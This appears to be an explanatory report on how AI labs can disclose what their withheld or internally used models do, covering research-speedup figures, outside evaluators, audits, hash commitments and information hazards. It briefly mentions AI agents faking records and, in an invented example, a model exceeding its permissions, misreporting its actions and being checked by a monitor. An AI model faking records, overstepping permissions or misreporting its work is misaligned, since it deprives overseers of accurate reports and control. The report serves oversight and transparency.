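Incident reports can expose passwords, victims' private data and ways of breaking in. A lab can leave these out and still explain what the AI agents did, what they were trying to achieve, and whether anyone was harmed. Readers need to know that the agents faked records, but the report can omit instructions for doing it.

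### Figures on internal use

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These estimates are relevant to whether AI could soon develop its own successors with little human help, one of the main worries about models that labs use internally.

Anthropic based the estimate on Claude models' ratings of how much Claude had contributed. The increase may be more reliable than the 26 per cent figure if Anthropic used the same model and the same rules to rate both months. An auditor could check the 26 per cent figure by asking people to rate 200 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

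Readers also need to know what the percentage is a share of. "Claude leads a quarter of the work" could mean a quarter of all tasks but none of the important ones, or a quarter of the projects that matter most to the next model.

A vague definition can make a figure almost meaningless. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score on an internal test of choosing the next step at difficult points in research rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. But the article describes the score both as how often Claude picked a better step than a human researcher and as how often it matched the researcher's judgement. A model that always agreed with the researcher would score zero by the first definition and 100 per cent by the second.

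Readers can easily mistake figures about staff productivity for figures about the pace of AI progress. The 132 engineers and researchers surveyed by Anthropic (2025) thought Claude made them about 50 per cent more productive. Brinsa reports that by October 2026, staff were saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

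Both October figures could be right. Suppose a research project takes 60 hours of staff work and 40 hours of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff 12 times faster, their part takes 5 hours. The whole project then takes 45 hours instead of 100, so it is only about 2.2 times faster.

Publishing such figures may encourage rivals to automate their own research. But a single percentage gives them little help with how to do it.

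### Reasons and thresholds

A lab can explain its decision at almost no risk, and the explanation is most useful if the lab set the threshold before it ran the tests. People can then compare the results with the threshold and see whether the lab followed it. When OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", people didn't learn what the bar was or how far below it the model fell.

How close a model came to a threshold can matter as much as whether it crossed the threshold. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two.

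METR read both versions and calculated from one of the private indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but someone who read only that could have assumed a factor of 1.5 and seen no reason to worry about the threshold.

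### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders need a way to check what a lab publishes, and the most direct is to let them test the model and publish what they find. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' reasoning. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the report.

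A lab will want to remove some details from a report, and readers should know when it has, because they might otherwise think the report is complete. For its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR negotiated a rule that Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used its right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

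### Audits of the lab's records

An auditor can check things that testing a model can't reveal, such as whether the lab has described its own data correctly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR found too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

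METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its argument. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. Without the audit, people might have accepted the right conclusion for poor reasons, and then trusted the same kind of survey to assess a more dangerous model.

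METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed was a much larger audit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

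METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4 times. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, and its team did not all agree.

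The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out the uncertainty, mentioning only that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate also applied only to well-specified tasks, where people can easily tell whether an answer is right.

The two investigations had opposite weaknesses. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood a narrow question and little time, but removed almost nothing important, so readers could see most of the evidence. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the start of METR's report, states that three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Anthropic allowed a much longer and broader inquiry but removed most of the key evidence. Readers got a cautious answer to a large question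 and had to rely on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledged.

### Cryptographic commitments

A lab can also prove that it had a finding on a certain date without revealing it at the time. It publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the finding straight away and the finding itself later, so that anyone can check that the finding matches the hash.

Short findings need extra protection. If a test had 50 attempts, there are only 51 possible results, and an outsider could hash a sentence for each one and see which matched. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random string before calculating the hash:

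published fingerprint = hash(random string + finding)

Later, the lab publishes both the finding and the string. Until then, outsiders would have to guess the string too, which is practically impossible.

Anthropic made commitments of this kind for Mythos Preview by publishing hashes of its reports on some unpatched flaws. Its deadline for publishing each report was 135 days after it reported the flaw, so the reports on flaws it had reported by the announcement on 7 April were due by 20 August. But people were arguing mostly about false alarms and how the model compared with other tools, and hashes of individual flaw reports could not settle either question.

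A lab could cheat by committing to two opposite predictions and later revealing only the one that came true. To prevent this, it can number its commitments and promise to reveal every prediction by a fixed date. People would then notice if it withheld one.

A lab can make a random sample of outputs more trustworthy by committing to the full set before drawing the sample. It could number 10,000 outputs, publish a hash of the whole file, and let the next public lottery draw determine which 300 to publish. The lab could not replace embarrassing outputs after the draw, but it could have left them out of the file from the start, so an auditor would still need to compare the file with the lab's logs.

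### Who chooses the evaluators?

Labs mostly choose who can examine their unreleased models. The evaluator METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it needs the labs' permission to do them. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

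Some evidence suggests that evaluators do not always lose access after criticizing a lab. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic still gave METR staff access for eleven weeks starting in August. But this is one case, and an evaluator that a lab never invites back may have little to publish.

A lab's control over which questions evaluators can investigate matters as much as its choice of evaluator. However independent METR and Redwood were, they could not investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, although METR received more data than it had expected.

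A government institute could choose evaluators from a list of qualified groups and let the lab object only on security grounds. A lab could also voluntarily let one of its critics nominate an evaluator. If that evaluator confirmed the lab's results, sceptics would have more reason to believe them.

### When information is dangerous

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. The hardest cases for withheld models are findings that show something is possible. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find old flaws in well-tested software, it could not show software companies that they should search their own code without also showing attackers that such a search was worth trying.

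The public can usually do without technical details. A legislator who knows that a model broke into a test network in 30 of 100 attempts learns nothing more about AI policy from the commands it used, but those commands could save an attacker weeks of work. So a lab should ask whether a detail would help anyone outside the lab make a decision, and whether it would help someone cause harm. The lab should leave out details that help only attackers. If a detail would help both decision-makers and attackers, the lab may be able to delay publishing it until the danger has passed, or give it only to people who need it for defence.

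Anthropic said it redacted METR's study to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help other labs speed up. If faster progress is dangerous, helping a rival is partly a safety problem. But a lab that cared only about profit would want to remove the same details, so outsiders can't infer its motive from the redactions.

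OpenAI made the opposite choice when it published its loss figures. Mowshowitz also quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspected, without inside knowledge, that the unredacted version of METR's study contained similar figures for Anthropic. If he was right, Anthropic published in December what it had considered too sensitive to share in November. Labs can change their minds about what they are willing to share, especially once a competitor has shared it.

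An outside evaluator can also help by stating whether it agrees that a redaction was necessary. METR does not always do this. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February risk report, notes that METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave out the non-public evidence.

### A model disclosure

Suppose a lab has built a model called Larch that is very good at breaking into computer networks, and has decided to withhold it. The lab could publish the following, in which all the numbers are invented:

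| What the lab publishes | Why |
|---|---|
| It will not offer Larch to the public. A rule it published last year forbids releasing any model that breaks into a standard test network in more than 5 of 50 attempts with safeguards on. It will test Larch again in three months and release it if the model passes. | People can compare the decision with the rule and know what would change it |
| Larch succeeded in 7 of 50 attempts with safeguards on and 31 of 50 with them off. The previous model succeeded in 1 and 8. Each attempt cost up to $500. The network had no defenders, and the lab has not tested Larch against a defended one. | Readers learn how much Larch adds and what the test leaves open |
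| Outside reviewers checked 400 of Larch's reports of software flaws, chosen at random before any filtering. They found that 232, or 58 per cent, were real. | Software companies can estimate how much checking they would need to do |
| Staff have used Larch since January for 90,000 tasks. It exceeded its permissions in 27 of them and misreported what it had done in 2 of those. The lab's monitor caught 16 of 20 staged violations, so the true number is probably higher than 27. | People can calculate a rate and judge how far to trust it |
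| Larch led about 15 per cent of the lab's research tasks last month. Human raters judged a random sample of 200 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. | People can see how much the lab already relies on a model it considers too dangerous to sell |
| The lab trained Larch with between 10^26 and 10^27 computing operations. It lists the types of training data, and gives the loss for Larch and its five predecessors. | Outsiders can follow the trend and estimate how soon others may catch up |
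| It publishes 300 outputs chosen by lottery, with dangerous passages blacked out. | Readers can see typical work as well as the lab's best examples |
| It publishes numbered hashes of reports on 212 unpatched flaws, with a date for opening each one. | People can later confirm that the lab had these findings when it made the announcement |
| A government institute chose two outside evaluators, who had six weeks with the model and the lab's records. They publish their own statement, including any disagreements. | Readers do not have to rely on the lab's word |

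The lab does not publish Larch's weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards. It also withholds details of unpatched flaws, names of affected products, and the instructions and transcripts from successful attacks. These would help attackers immediately and add little to a debate about whether to release Larch. The lab publishes the monitor's success rate but not how the monitor works or which four staged violations it missed, because an attacker could use that information to avoid detection.

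The lab also withholds the exact mixture of training data, the model's design and the training methods, and admits that it does so mostly for commercial reasons. It labels each omission as either safety-related or commercial, and the evaluators, who have seen the missing material, state whether they agree with each label.
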